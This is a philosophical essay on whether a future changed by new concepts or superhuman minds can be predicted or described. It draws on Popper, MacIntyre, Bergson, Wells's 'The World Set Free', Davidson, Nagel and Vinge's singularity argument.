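# Can a Transformed Future Be Described? The Limits and Standards of Writing about Unforeseeable Change

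## What it would mean to describe a future unlike the present

Whether people can describe a future very unlike their own time is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and its limits. The question doesn't arise for most forecasts, because they use ideas their readers already have. In a forecast of next year's wheat harvest, for example, only the numbers are in doubt. Description becomes difficult when a change may bring new ideas, as with the arrival of minds more capable than human ones, or of ways of life that nobody yet has words for.

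An example from the past makes the difficulty easier to see, because the answers are in. Suppose that in 1800 someone asks a well-informed Londoner what great cities will be like in 2000. London has about a million inhabitants. The Londoner knows the steam engine and has heard of the towers from which French officials pass signals across the country by semaphore. Consider three things the Londoner might try to say:

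- Great cities will hold many more people, and people will travel between them much faster. The Londoner can say this outright, since every idea in it was in daily use in 1800.
- Messages will reach the far side of the world in an instant. The Londoner can say this too, but only by function: the sentence states what the thing does and leaves a blank where the workings should be. Semaphore suggests the wish for such a thing, and nothing in 1800 supplies radio or the optical cable.
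- Much of the city's business will run on software. This the Londoner cannot say. The missing word is the small part of the trouble. The claim needs the idea of a general-purpose machine whose work changes with the instructions it holds, and the further idea that people can write, copy and sell those instructions apart from any machine.

### Four things a writer may be trying to do

A writer who tries to answer the Londoner's question may want to predict the future, describe its features, refer to something in it, or convey what living in it would be like. People often confuse these aims, so a failure at one looks like a failure at all of them.

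Prediction here means giving some possible futures more probability than others. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed this definition in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a symposium on the claim by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that the future becomes unknowable once superhuman intelligence exists. Nielsen gave the example of the American presidential election between Clinton and Dole, in which nobody could be certain beforehand that Clinton would win, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, the Londoner who thinks London is more likely to grow than to shrink has made a prediction, even without giving a date or a figure.

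The standard is low, but applying it is complicated because equal probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed. If the list is "larger, smaller, the same size", "larger" has a probability of one third. If "larger" is split into "up to twice as large" and "more than twice as large", the list has four entries and the probability of "larger" rises to one half. Any prediction therefore depends on a list of possibilities, and a bad list can spoil the prediction before any probabilities are calculated.

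Describing a future means stating features of it, such as its size, its machines, who governs and who cooks. A description need not include any claim about probability. The Londoner could write a scenario, meaning a detailed, connected account of one way the future might go, in which tethered balloons light the streets of Paris. The Londoner could describe even the lamplighters' uniforms and still think the scenario no more probable than a dozen others.

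The philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished between using a description to give a name's meaning and using it only to pick out the person the name refers to. Cohen (2008), in *Kripke*, explains that "the most famous pupil of Plato" can pick out the man called "Aristotle" without being what the name means. A speaker can also refer to someone without knowing a description that fits only that person. Sider, in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, quotes Kripke's case of a person who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but cannot identify him uniquely. The speaker still refers to Feynman, because a chain of conversation leads back to him.

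The Londoner of 1800 can refer to future things by describing them. "Whatever London clerks use in 2000 to keep their accounts" turned out to refer to accounting software, though the description gives no idea what software is. The Londoner can't refer to software through a chain of talk, because nobody in 1800 could have heard about it from people in 2000.

A puzzle from the philosopher Arthur Prior, which Adams (1986) examines in *Time and Thisness*, shows how much this matters. A prophet who lives before Caesar and Antony foretells that one person will be called Caesar and be murdered, and that another will be called Antony and dally with Cleopatra. Then the prophet reconsiders. Perhaps the second person will be Caesar and the first will be Antony. Prior called the switch spurious. Nothing could make one version right and the other wrong, because the prophet had foretold only people of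 a certain description, never Caesar himself. Adams notes more than one possible explanation. There may have been no propositions about Caesar in particular before he existed, which is Adams's own view, though he defends it with a different argument. Or such propositions may have existed, but the prophet had no access to them because no causal chain could run from a man not yet alive to the prophet's thoughts. On either explanation, someone writing about the future can refer only to whoever or whatever will fit a description. If the wrong thing fits it, the writer has no contact with the right one that could correct the mistake.

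The remaining task is to convey what it would be like to live in such a future. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person something that can't be learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives her example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Someone who has never eaten it can hear that it smells like dead rats and still not know what it is like to taste it. Paul's main case is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* records several replies. Harman holds that raising a much younger sibling gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that a person with experience that close may already have gone through the change. Kind thinks the obstacle is weak imagination, and that someone with a good enough imagination could start from an evening's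 babysitting and work up by degrees to imagining having a child. Harman's and Kind's replies are weakest for changes like gaining a new sense, where there is no similar experience to start from.

Kind's idea of scaling up fits the Londoner rather well in places. The Londoner could begin to imagine a city of seven million from a market street at noon, and a fast train from a gallop on a good horse, but would have much less to scale up from when imagining an afternoon of work at a screen. The Londoner is also worse off than the prospective parent, who can ask people who already have children, because nobody who has lived in 2000 is available to ask.

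These tasks can be separated in practice. In the symposium on Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that someone might know which values will govern a world of superhuman minds, and predict a good deal about it from that, while having no idea how life there would feel. Hal Finney made a related point about butterflies in one of the *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). A butterfly instinctively avoids large animals, including humans. Since some humans do try to catch butterflies, this instinct works as a correct model of the one part of human behaviour that matters to the butterfly, which understands nothing else about people. The example shows that prediction without understanding is possible. It gives less support to the idea that people could predict a new kind of mind, because evolution had a very long time to adapt butterflies to the animals around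 them, and people will have had no similar period of trial and error.

Prediction still depends on description or reference, because a probability has to attach to some claim. A writer who can neither describe a thing, even by its function, nor refer to it cannot predict anything about it. But referring to it can be enough. The Londoner can predict that whatever clerks use in 2000 will be quicker than pen and ledger, and this is true of software even though the Londoner has no notion of it.

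### Three kinds of ignorance

The obstacle to these tasks is ignorance, and different kinds of ignorance call for different remedies. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book on reasoning about possibilities one has not thought of, begins with a conservationist in Australia who wants to clear an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She can release a moth that might eat it. If she assigns a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus, she must assign 0.1 to it not doing so to be consistent. This is ordinary uncertainty, because she has a list of outcomes and does not know which one will occur.

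Her list may also be too short. The moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. She knows what a pest is but has not thought of this possibility. Sometimes a person lacks the concepts to state an outcome. Steele and Stefánsson's examples are the greenhouse effect, which was beyond the scientific understanding of the early industrialists, and the electron, which nobody could have thought about before the late nineteenth century. They count the greenhouse effect as a new combination of concepts and the electron as an entirely new concept.

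Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness" for both the short list and the missing concept, and consider the line between them far from sharp. This makes sense for studying decisions, since a possibility missing for either reason plays no part in the decision. The distinction matters more in writing about the future. An hour's thought or a talk with a gardener might have fixed the conservationist's list, but no amount of review would have added the electron to it.

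All three kinds are present in 1800. The Londoner does not know whether London will have two million people or seven million in 2000. They have probably not considered that the streets will have almost no horses by then, though any child of the time could have understood the idea. They cannot even wonder about software.

Even a careful forecaster can go wrong if the list of possible outcomes omits what actually happens. Better probabilities for the listed outcomes then help little. The economist Robin Hanson asked what probabilities his ancestor in 1898 would have given to various outcomes, and argued that any difference from his own meant his forecasts would now be better. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered that this was true but not very helpful, since someone in 1898 would probably have spread the probability over human futures and ignored any future that follows the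 arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Lacking a concept is mathematically different from thinking a claim unlikely. In the standard theory that Steele and Stefánsson start from, a person assigns probabilities to a set of propositions. If A and B belong to the set, so do "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". When A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, and a proposition that must be true has probability one. The Londoner's propositions cannot be combined using "and", "or" and "not" to form "most business runs on software", so the Londoner assigns that claim no probability at all, rather than a low one.

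A list of possible outcomes can grow in two ways, and the difference affects what a writer can get right in advance. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a tenant who expects the rent either to rise or not to rise, and who then realises that the landlord might sell the flat. They call this expansion, because the new outcome is inconsistent with everything on the old list. Later the tenant sees that interest rates might change, which splits outcomes already on the list into finer ones. They call this refinement. A new concept can arrive by refinement. The Londoner could have predicted that "clerks will have a quicker way to keep accounts", and software turned out to be one way for that to come true. A statement of function can therefore remain true even when new ideas arrive that its author never had, but it can also leave out nearly everything of interest. A reader of the claim about accounts could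 not have learned from it that machines of the same sort would play music and guide aircraft.

People can also know that their lists are incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson compare the reasoner to a driver who cannot see the potholes ahead but can still drive defensively. The Londoner could have said with some confidence that the cities of 2000 would contain inventions for which English had no word, and could have set aside some probability, known as a catch-all, for what nobody had listed. Steele and Stefánsson later applied the same idea to the life-changing choices Paul describes, in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* (2022). They think these choices are best seen as cases where a person expects to become aware of more than she is now. If they are right, the prospective parent and the Londoner have much the same problem on different scales.

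### Transformative change and conceptual novelty

Conceptual novelty is the arrival of an idea that people cannot fully state in the concepts available before it. A change is transformative if people living before it lack some of the concepts needed to describe life after it. A change can be enormous without being transformative. If London had grown to seven million people but otherwise stayed as it was in 1800, a Londoner of 1800 could have described the result. Paul's "transformative experience" is narrower because it concerns what happens to one person and may involve nothing that is new to anybody else.

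The word "fully" matters here because the Londoner could have partially described a computer running software, in words available at the time, as "a machine that obeys written orders". But a reader of 1800 would have pictured a musical box or a clockwork figure and drawn almost none of the right conclusions. The phrase seems apt today because its readers already know what it describes. Some cases will be borderline, and software may be nearer the border than the electron is.

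Lacking a concept is also different from being unable to acquire it. A patient teacher from 2000 could have taught the Londoner what software is. In his comment on Vinge, Hanson accepted that the best understanding of future minds may need concepts nobody has yet developed, but saw little reason to think they couldn't be explained to people now alive. Transformative change as defined here requires only that the concepts be missing beforehand.

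### Two questions and the main answers

The Londoner who foresaw faster messages was right about the direction of change but could not have said where it would lead. This raises two questions. Can a writer indicate the direction of a change without being able to say where it will end? And what should readers expect of writing that tries to do this?

On the strictest view, nobody can describe a new idea in advance, because a full description would already be the idea. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge places "an opaque wall across the future" at the arrival of minds greater than human ones, beyond which we cannot predict. Others, including Hanson and Nielsen, think that physical law, incentives or known goals can show what such a future rules out or makes likely, which permits a constraint-based description that leaves the details blank. The philosopher Jonathan Lear holds that people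 can hope for a good they do not yet have the concepts to understand, and he calls this radical hope. Defenders of comparative judgment believe that people can rank one state of affairs above another without knowing which is best. Some critics of utopias would rather nobody pictured good futures at all. Still others think the uncertainty is so deep that speculation about such futures should stop.

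## The argument that new ideas cannot be described in advance

The view that nobody can describe a new idea in advance owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, his main targets were writers who claim to have found the laws or rhythms of history and to predict from them where humanity is going. He called their theories historicist. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) names Plato, Hegel, Marx and Oswald Spengler, author of *The Decline of the West*, among Popper's targets.

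Popper had long thought historicism a method that bears no fruit. In the book's preface he claimed to have gone further and refuted it, as Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* relates. The core of the refutation is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
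3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history to set beside theoretical physics, and that historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

### Testing Popper's premises

The first premise is easy to accept. McDonough mentions antibiotics and Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land.

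The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper found it convincing because people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow, but he admitted that this was not a proof. His account of science gives the premise some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a new theory must go beyond existing knowledge and needs a leap of imagination, and he agreed with Einstein that no logical path leads to the laws of science. If no procedure leads from the evidence to the next theory, nobody can use one to work out that theory in advance.

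In *The Open Universe* (1982), he also offered a formal proof that no predictor can predict its own future results by scientific means. Roughly, if a machine calculates today the result it was due to reach tomorrow, it has reached that result today. If the calculation takes until tomorrow, the answer comes too late to be a prediction. McDonough traces the second premise instead to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too disorderly for long-range prediction. The proof doesn't depend on that belief, because it applies even to calculating machines, which are like clocks.

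The proof applies only to a predictor's predictions about itself. A teacher can predict fairly well what a class will know by the summer, because the teacher already knows it. Humanity has no such teacher, so Popper extended the proof to societies of predictors.

Even so, the second premise is too broad. In 1918 nobody knew whether the sun bends starlight as much as Einstein's theory predicted. Astronomers knew that the eclipse of 1919 might settle the question, and they could list the possible answers in advance and put odds on them. They could therefore say in what direction their knowledge was about to grow. But they could not have listed the answers to a question that nobody had yet framed, so the premise is much stronger when it covers only new concepts.

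The premises also do not establish the conclusion, because new knowledge may strongly influence history and still leave some features of the future much as they would have been without it. Similarly, a ship's captain who cannot predict the wind can still predict the tide, although both affect the voyage. Popper accepted part of this. He allowed that economists, for instance, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he directed his argument at predictions of whole epochs, such as the claim that capitalism must give way to socialism. Prediction here means only giving some futures more probability than others, which is a much smaller claim than the ones he attacked.

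Publishing a forecast can also change the knowledge on which the outcome depends. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change their practices to prevent the revolution he foresaw. Marx is a disputed example, since Mises Wire mentions a reading on which he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. The problem would remain for anyone who did claim that an outcome was inevitable.

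### MacIntyre and the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument about new concepts its best-known form in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). He credits the example to Popper, whose lectures he attended as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, struggling to find words for the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented in the explanation.

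MacIntyre argues that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent. To predict the invention of the wheel, a person must say what a wheel is, which requires having the concept. But the arrival of the concept was the event to be predicted, so by the time anyone can state the prediction, it has already come true.

MacIntyre was attacking managers' and social scientists' claims to a predictive expertise that would justify their authority. Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, traces this critique to an anti-elitist humanism that MacIntyre took from the early British New Left. MacIntyre accepted that some of social life is predictable, since people keep to timetables and more of them catch colds in winter.

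The argument is strongest for the wheel, because the idea of a wheel is most of the invention. Someone who heard it described could start making one right away with a log and a stone axe. Other inventions can be described long before anyone can build them. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about four hundred years before the first powered aeroplane flight, and a reader of his notebooks could have predicted that people would one day fly without inventing the aeroplane.

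It is also possible to say only partly what a thing is. The Stone Age speaker might have said only that someone would find a way to make heavy loads roll. That gives part of the concept of a wheel, and a clever listener might work out the rest, but it is not yet the whole concept. MacIntyre's reasoning applies to a full statement of the new idea, and it gives no reason to think that every partial statement must either fail or turn into the invention itself.

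### Bergson and the possible

The French philosopher Henri Bergson made the more radical claim that the usual belief that a thing is possible before it becomes real is an illusion. He made it in "The Possible and the Real", an essay that grew out of a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1920. Crealectics' *Creation of the Possible (Bergson)* (2020) quotes his line that the artist "is creating the possible as well as the real".

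Sinclair (2014) sets out Bergson's argument in *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty*. Bergson takes a possible event to be one that somebody could have represented in advance. If *Hamlet* had been possible before Shakespeare wrote it, somebody could have had the complete and exact play in mind. But anyone who did would have composed it, and would have been Shakespeare. So the play was not possible beforehand, and people came to think otherwise only after it existed. Bergson says the same of a symphony, which exists as soon as the composer has a precise and complete idea of it.

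This argument closely resembles the one about the wheel, and it has the same weakness in the words "precise and complete". In the 1920 version of the paper, Bergson held that a possible thing must be representable in advance at least "more or less vaguely". The example of *Hamlet* does not show that this condition went unmet. An earlier play about Hamlet, now lost, had been on the London stage in the 1590s, and a playgoer could easily have imagined a better one, with a fair idea of its plot but no idea of its soliloquies.

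Bergson granted that *Hamlet* was possible beforehand only in the sense that nothing prevented it from being written. Sinclair argues that Bergson should have granted more. A block of marble and a sculptor's skill may make a statue possible even if nobody can foresee its form, so being unable to conceive the statue doesn't show that it wasn't already possible. If Sinclair is right, Bergson mistook a limit on what people can know beforehand for a fact about what exists.

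Bergson thought that every moment of life contains something unforeseeable. His example is a meeting with colleagues, which always leaves a fresh impression however carefully he has pictured it. But people can still predict meetings well enough to plan for them. If the future of literature is unforeseeable only in the way that a meeting is, his argument gives no special reason to avoid describing transformative change.

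Bergson's account of hindsight is the most useful part of his work for judging old predictions. In the introduction to *La pensée et le mouvant*, the 1934 book in which the essay appeared in French, he observed that Romantic writers changed how readers saw the classical writers before them. Readers found a romantic side to classicism that nobody could have identified before there was Romanticism to compare it with. Similarly, a vague phrase in an old forecast can look like foresight to a reader who already knows what it turned out to fit.

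### What the argument leaves open

The Stone Age speaker cannot predict the wheel but could make many other predictions, including that somebody will someday make something new. The Londoner could likewise expect inventions that English had no word for. The evidence for such a prediction would have been thin in the Stone Age, when a person might live and die without seeing a new tool, but by 1900 it was overwhelming. Popper's first premise assumes that knowledge grows, so he can hardly object to someone's expecting it to keep growing, though this prediction conveys very little information.

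Describing a future invention by its function tells listeners more. "Somebody will find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them" describes the wheel using only the ideas of stones, dragging and ease. But it also describes rafts and oxen, so listeners would not know which to prepare for. This kind of description also works only for wants that people already have. Someone who has never wished to know the time to the minute will not predict a device for telling it, even by function. New wants are as much a part of transformative change as new machines, and a speaker cannot name a function that serves a want nobody has yet.

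People can also rule out some future developments. Popper thought of scientific laws as prohibitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the law of the conservation of energy amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. An engineer who knew that law in 1860 could say that no engine in 2000 would run for ever without fuel, even one built on principles nobody in 1860 could have stated. Such a prohibition is only as reliable as the law behind it, and Popper thought every law open to refutation. People can also mistake a gap in their skill for a law. Before the First World War nobody could speed up the decay of a radioactive element, and a cautious person might have concluded that nobody ever would.

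### Wells's atomic bombs

H. G. Wells did not draw that conclusion. His novel *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914), written in 1913, describes a world that learns to release the energy in atoms and then fights a war with it. Wells acknowledged in the dedication that long passages came from a chapter of *The Interpretation of Radium* by the chemist Frederick Soddy, so the science was as good as a novelist could get.

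Early in Wells's book, a professor named Rufus lectures in Edinburgh with a bottle of uranium oxide in front of him. He tells his audience that the atoms in the bottle hold at least as much energy as a hundred and sixty tons of coal, and that this energy leaks away very slowly as the uranium turns into other elements. If people could speed up the process, they could use it to light cities and drive liners, or to blow up everything around them. Nobody has any idea how to do this, he says, but somebody will. Wells describes the invention by what it would do and leaves out how it would work, as he had to if MacIntyre is right.

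The rest of the novel fills the blank with invention, and it can be compared with what happened.

| What Wells described | What happened |
|---|---|
| A chemist named Holsten makes atoms break up on demand in 1933 | The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933; chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938 |
| Atomic engines enter power stations in 1953, then cars and aeroplanes | A Soviet nuclear station supplied electricity in 1954; atomic cars and airliners never came |
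| Atomic engines replace the steam engine | Nuclear power stations boil water and run on steam |
| Airmen drop atomic bombs on capital cities in a war of the 1950s | American airmen dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 |
| Each bomb goes on exploding for weeks, months or years | A real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second |
| Bombed ground stays radioactive long afterwards | Radioactivity lingers at bomb sites, and some test sites remain contaminated |
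| The world's rulers meet and give up war | The great powers built thousands more bombs |

Wells predicted the effects of the new energy better than he predicted how it would work. His bombs are lumps of an imaginary element, Carolinum, which gives out half its energy in seventeen days, half of the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on. The bomber bites off a stud to let in the air and heaves the bomb over the side by hand, and the bomb leaves behind something like a small volcano. Wells took the half-life from the science of 1913 and made a weapon by imagining a faster decay. His account lacked the ideas behind the real bomb, because physicists did not discover the neutron, the particle that splits uranium atoms, until 1932.

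Wells came closest to the missing idea in one detail of the bomb. Air activates a substance he calls "inducive", which makes the outer layer of Carolinum start to break up. This releases fresh inducive, which carries the process further into the bomb. Each step produces what the next one needs, which is the general pattern of a chain reaction. But Wells invented the word "inducive" without knowing what the mechanism was, so a physicist of 1914 could not have learned it from the passage.

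As Bergson's point about hindsight suggests, a reader who knows about Hiroshima will notice the aircraft and the burning cities and overlook the gold that Wells's engines produce as waste. But Wells himself wrote in a 1921 preface, before anyone had released atomic energy, that the story had far more misses than hits. He called himself a slow prophet because he had set in 1956 a great war that broke out within months of publication.

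One reader used the description before the outcome was known, which is better evidence that it was worth something. After thinking of the chain reaction, Szilard took out a patent and tried to keep it secret. In a recollection quoted in doc.surf's *the world set free*, he explained that he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H.G. Wells". Years before anyone started a chain reaction, the novel had shown him what would be at stake, though it could not have taught him how to start one.

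Wells's success doesn't refute MacIntyre, because Wells never stated a radically new concept. Where he needed one, he made up a word. His case does show that a writer can leave a concept unexplained and still describe very important consequences. Wells could do this because the consequences were mostly of familiar kinds, such as cheap power, ruined industries and burning cities. He missed the least familiar one, the long standoff in which each side kept its bombs so that neither would use them.

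Holsten also shows a limit of the wheel argument when he considers burning his papers and decides that somebody else would make the same discovery within twenty years. He can predict this because he already has the idea. MacIntyre's reasoning applies to the first time anyone has a concept, and that first person can still predict how others will reach it.

### Whether a future could lie wholly beyond our concepts

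Wells shared many concepts with the people of 1945, including those of a city and a war. Without shared concepts, he could not have described anything by its function. This leaves open whether a future could have nothing in common with the present.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) gives the best-known argument that the idea of a conceptual scheme wholly different from ours makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that people use to sort and describe the world. Davidson ties having a scheme to having a language, so people with a wholly different scheme would speak a language that nobody could translate into ours. The natural reason to count it as a scheme at all is that it fits the world, and Davidson argues that this can only mean that its sentences are largely true. A wholly alien scheme would then be a set of sentences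 that are largely true but that we cannot translate.

Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of the phrase "true but untranslatable." He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to state when each of its sentences is true. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the German sentence. If our best understanding of truth in a language depends on translation in this way, the phrase has no meaning.

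Davidson then turns to partial failure, where most of a language can be translated into ours but some of it can't. He argues that to interpret anyone, we must assume that most of their beliefs are true, since otherwise we could not begin to match their words to things. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) The friend may have misjudged the mast's position or may use the word differently. We choose the reading that makes the best sense of everything else the friend says. Davidson concludes that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs, and so no clear case in which we must say that others have a different conceptual scheme.

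Davidson's argument about translation implies that a writer cannot establish that the year 3000 is beyond our concepts by imagining a thousand years of small steps. He considers a chain of languages, each translatable into its neighbour, that ends in one we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can make nothing of Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we could tell that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translate".

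Davidson's argument is strong against anyone who claims to have found a wholly alien conceptual scheme, but it is weaker as an account of what could exist, because it infers what thought is from what we could recognise as thought. Thomas Nagel objects to this inference in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argues that the world may contain things human beings could never conceive, and that it is a kind of idealism to suppose that reality is limited to what we or our descendants could conceive.

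Nagel starts from the undisputed fact that people blind from birth lack something in their understanding of colour. He then asks us to imagine people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could talk, and they would know a good deal about the world, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like this, the theorem would still be true, even though nobody could ever think it. A philosopher among them who suggested that there might be truths beyond them all would be right, and another who objected that the suggestion made no sense, because nobody could translate such truths into their language, would be wrong. Nagel thinks that we may be in the same position with respect to some greater kind of mind, and that there could be truths beyond us even if no such mind existed.

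A follower of Davidson could fairly reply that the nine-year-olds share most of our concepts, including number, cause and what it is to get a sum right. The example therefore describes a partial failure of translation and doesn't show that there could be thinkers with whom we shared no concepts. This reply protects Davidson's argument against the possibility of total failure, but he still seems to take partial failure too lightly. When a nine-year-old cannot follow an adult's explanation of Gödel's theorem, the child lacks concepts that the adult has and can name, which is more than a difference in their beliefs about arithmetic.

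It remains doubtful that a future could be wholly alien to us. Nagel can claim that it could, but nobody has explained what would make such a future one of thinking beings. It is much harder to deny that people could lack some of the concepts needed to describe a future in advance, and that is all transformative change requires.

The nine-year-olds could never learn the theorem, so they also differ from the Londoner of 1800, who lacked the idea of software but could have learned it. Davidson's argument does not help us tell beforehand whether an idea is one we could learn or one we never could, and Nagel does not estimate how often the second kind arises. His example shows that human beings might have such a limit, which is part of what Vinge needs for his claim about greater minds, but it does not show that we will encounter it.

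After the change, people who had learned what software was could go back to the old phrase about a quicker way of keeping accounts and say what it had left out. But if a change depended on ideas that no human could learn, the people living through it would still be describing those ideas by their effects.

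## The argument that greater minds make the future unknowable

Vernor Vinge first encountered the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* magazine printed in 1966, is about a chimpanzee that gains something like human intelligence through a link to a computer. He thought the important story would have been a sequel about the first human whose intelligence was increased as much. He never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

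Campbell had found a real difficulty. A novelist can easily say that a character is a great mathematician, but to print the character's new theorem, the novelist must prove it or borrow it from somebody who has. Nobody can supply the thoughts of a mind greater than any that has existed. Vinge concluded that authors should keep characters with such minds offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise or (his own addition) when senile.

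### From fiction to forecast

Vinge (1993) later turned this difficulty into a claim about history, arguing in *Technological Singularity* that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones. These might be computers, networks that "wake up", people closely linked to machines, or people enhanced through biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a word the mathematician John von Neumann had already used for the point to which accelerating progress seemed to lead. Vinge thought that fast progress without superhuman minds would not amount to a singularity and would give people only a glut of new riches that they never properly absorbed.

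In his essay, Vinge writes that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall across the future." They had once placed superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable much sooner. This is weak evidence about the future itself, because a story needs motives, scenes and dialogue, whereas a prediction can be as simple as a judgment that one outcome is more likely than another.

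Vinge's better argument starts by distinguishing weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but faster, which people can imagine fairly well. Vinge asked readers to suppose that they are locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years to plan, he argued, the prisoners would find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind differs from a human mind in more than speed, as a human mind differs from a dog's. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

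He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, to grow or shrink to suit the problem, and to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. He thought traditional ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that can communicate only slowly. He made these detailed predictions even though he argued that such minds would make the future unknowable.

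### The goldfish

Vinge often used a goldfish to make this point in interviews. He told Wired (2012) that somebody could explain our world to Mark Twain but not to a goldfish. Twain, like the Londoner of 1800, lacks many concepts that a patient teacher could supply, whereas a goldfish is unable to learn them.

The comparison supports an argument that goes further than Popper's or MacIntyre's. They were concerned with ideas that nobody has had yet, and Vinge with ideas that people might never be able to have. What a mind can achieve, understand and care about depends on its capacities. A goldfish cannot follow a conversation, however much time or instruction it gets. If the new minds exceed human minds as far as human minds exceed those of goldfish, people could not follow what the new minds did even while watching them. Once such minds direct events, what happens depends on their thoughts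 and aims, so people now cannot know the future from that point on.

The argument is most persuasive about values. A goldfish guessing what people want might imagine much more of what goldfish want, such as clean water and endless food, but it would never think of opera. Human writers who expect greater minds to want more knowledge, longer lives or more territory may be making the same mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, explained that people make this mistake by imagining one change and filling in everything else from the present. They don't notice that the rest depends on causes, such as evolution and competition for limited resources, that may no longer operate.

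### The symposium of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity usually ranged too widely to examine anything closely. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. They and anyone else who wished to join then continued the discussion for two weeks that September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge noticed that most of these commentators doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people had usually doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence.

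Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people were making under the name "singularity": that progress will become almost vertical, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Later writers have found the separation useful. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011), for example, lists Vinge's limit on prediction as one meaning of the word, then sets it aside to discuss how machine superintelligence might come about.

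Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim. It means that people not only know little about the world after the singularity but cannot know more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the results of anything they did now.

That would be unwelcome, but it doesn't make the claim false, since people may really be unable to steer the outcome. They would also still have a reason to act, because someone who knew nothing about the world after the singularity might prefer to stay where they know roughly what they have. Bostrom's point works better as a test of who believes the claim, because Vinge himself seems not to. He compares the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start, and says that people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which push is right. He had hoped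 that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building artificial minds, and was sorry to find he could not be sure. Judging one route safer than the other requires predicting something about where each leads.

### Whether people are like goldfish

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison because he did not think that minds fall on a single scale, with each creature unable to comprehend those well above it. He thought the most important recent step in evolution was probably the development of general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems to understand nothing abstractly, but people do think abstractly, so a greater mind would not be beyond them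 in the same way.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar case using computers. Unlike a wristwatch, which differs from a computer in kind, an old computer can in principle work through anything a new one can, if it has enough time and storage. Sullivan thought that many people, at least, were already general computers in this sense, so he believed that no greater mind could do something a broad-minded person could not understand, "given time and data". He admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

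Sullivan's condition about time can be very hard to meet. In 2016 three researchers used a supercomputer to settle a question about whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary, but nobody will ever read it through. Mathematicians understand what it proves and can check it with another program, but they cannot follow it as they follow a proof in Euclid. A greater mind's reasons might often be like this. People would know some of its conclusions and have grounds to trust them without grasping how it reached them, which is less than Sullivan hoped for but far more than a goldfish has.

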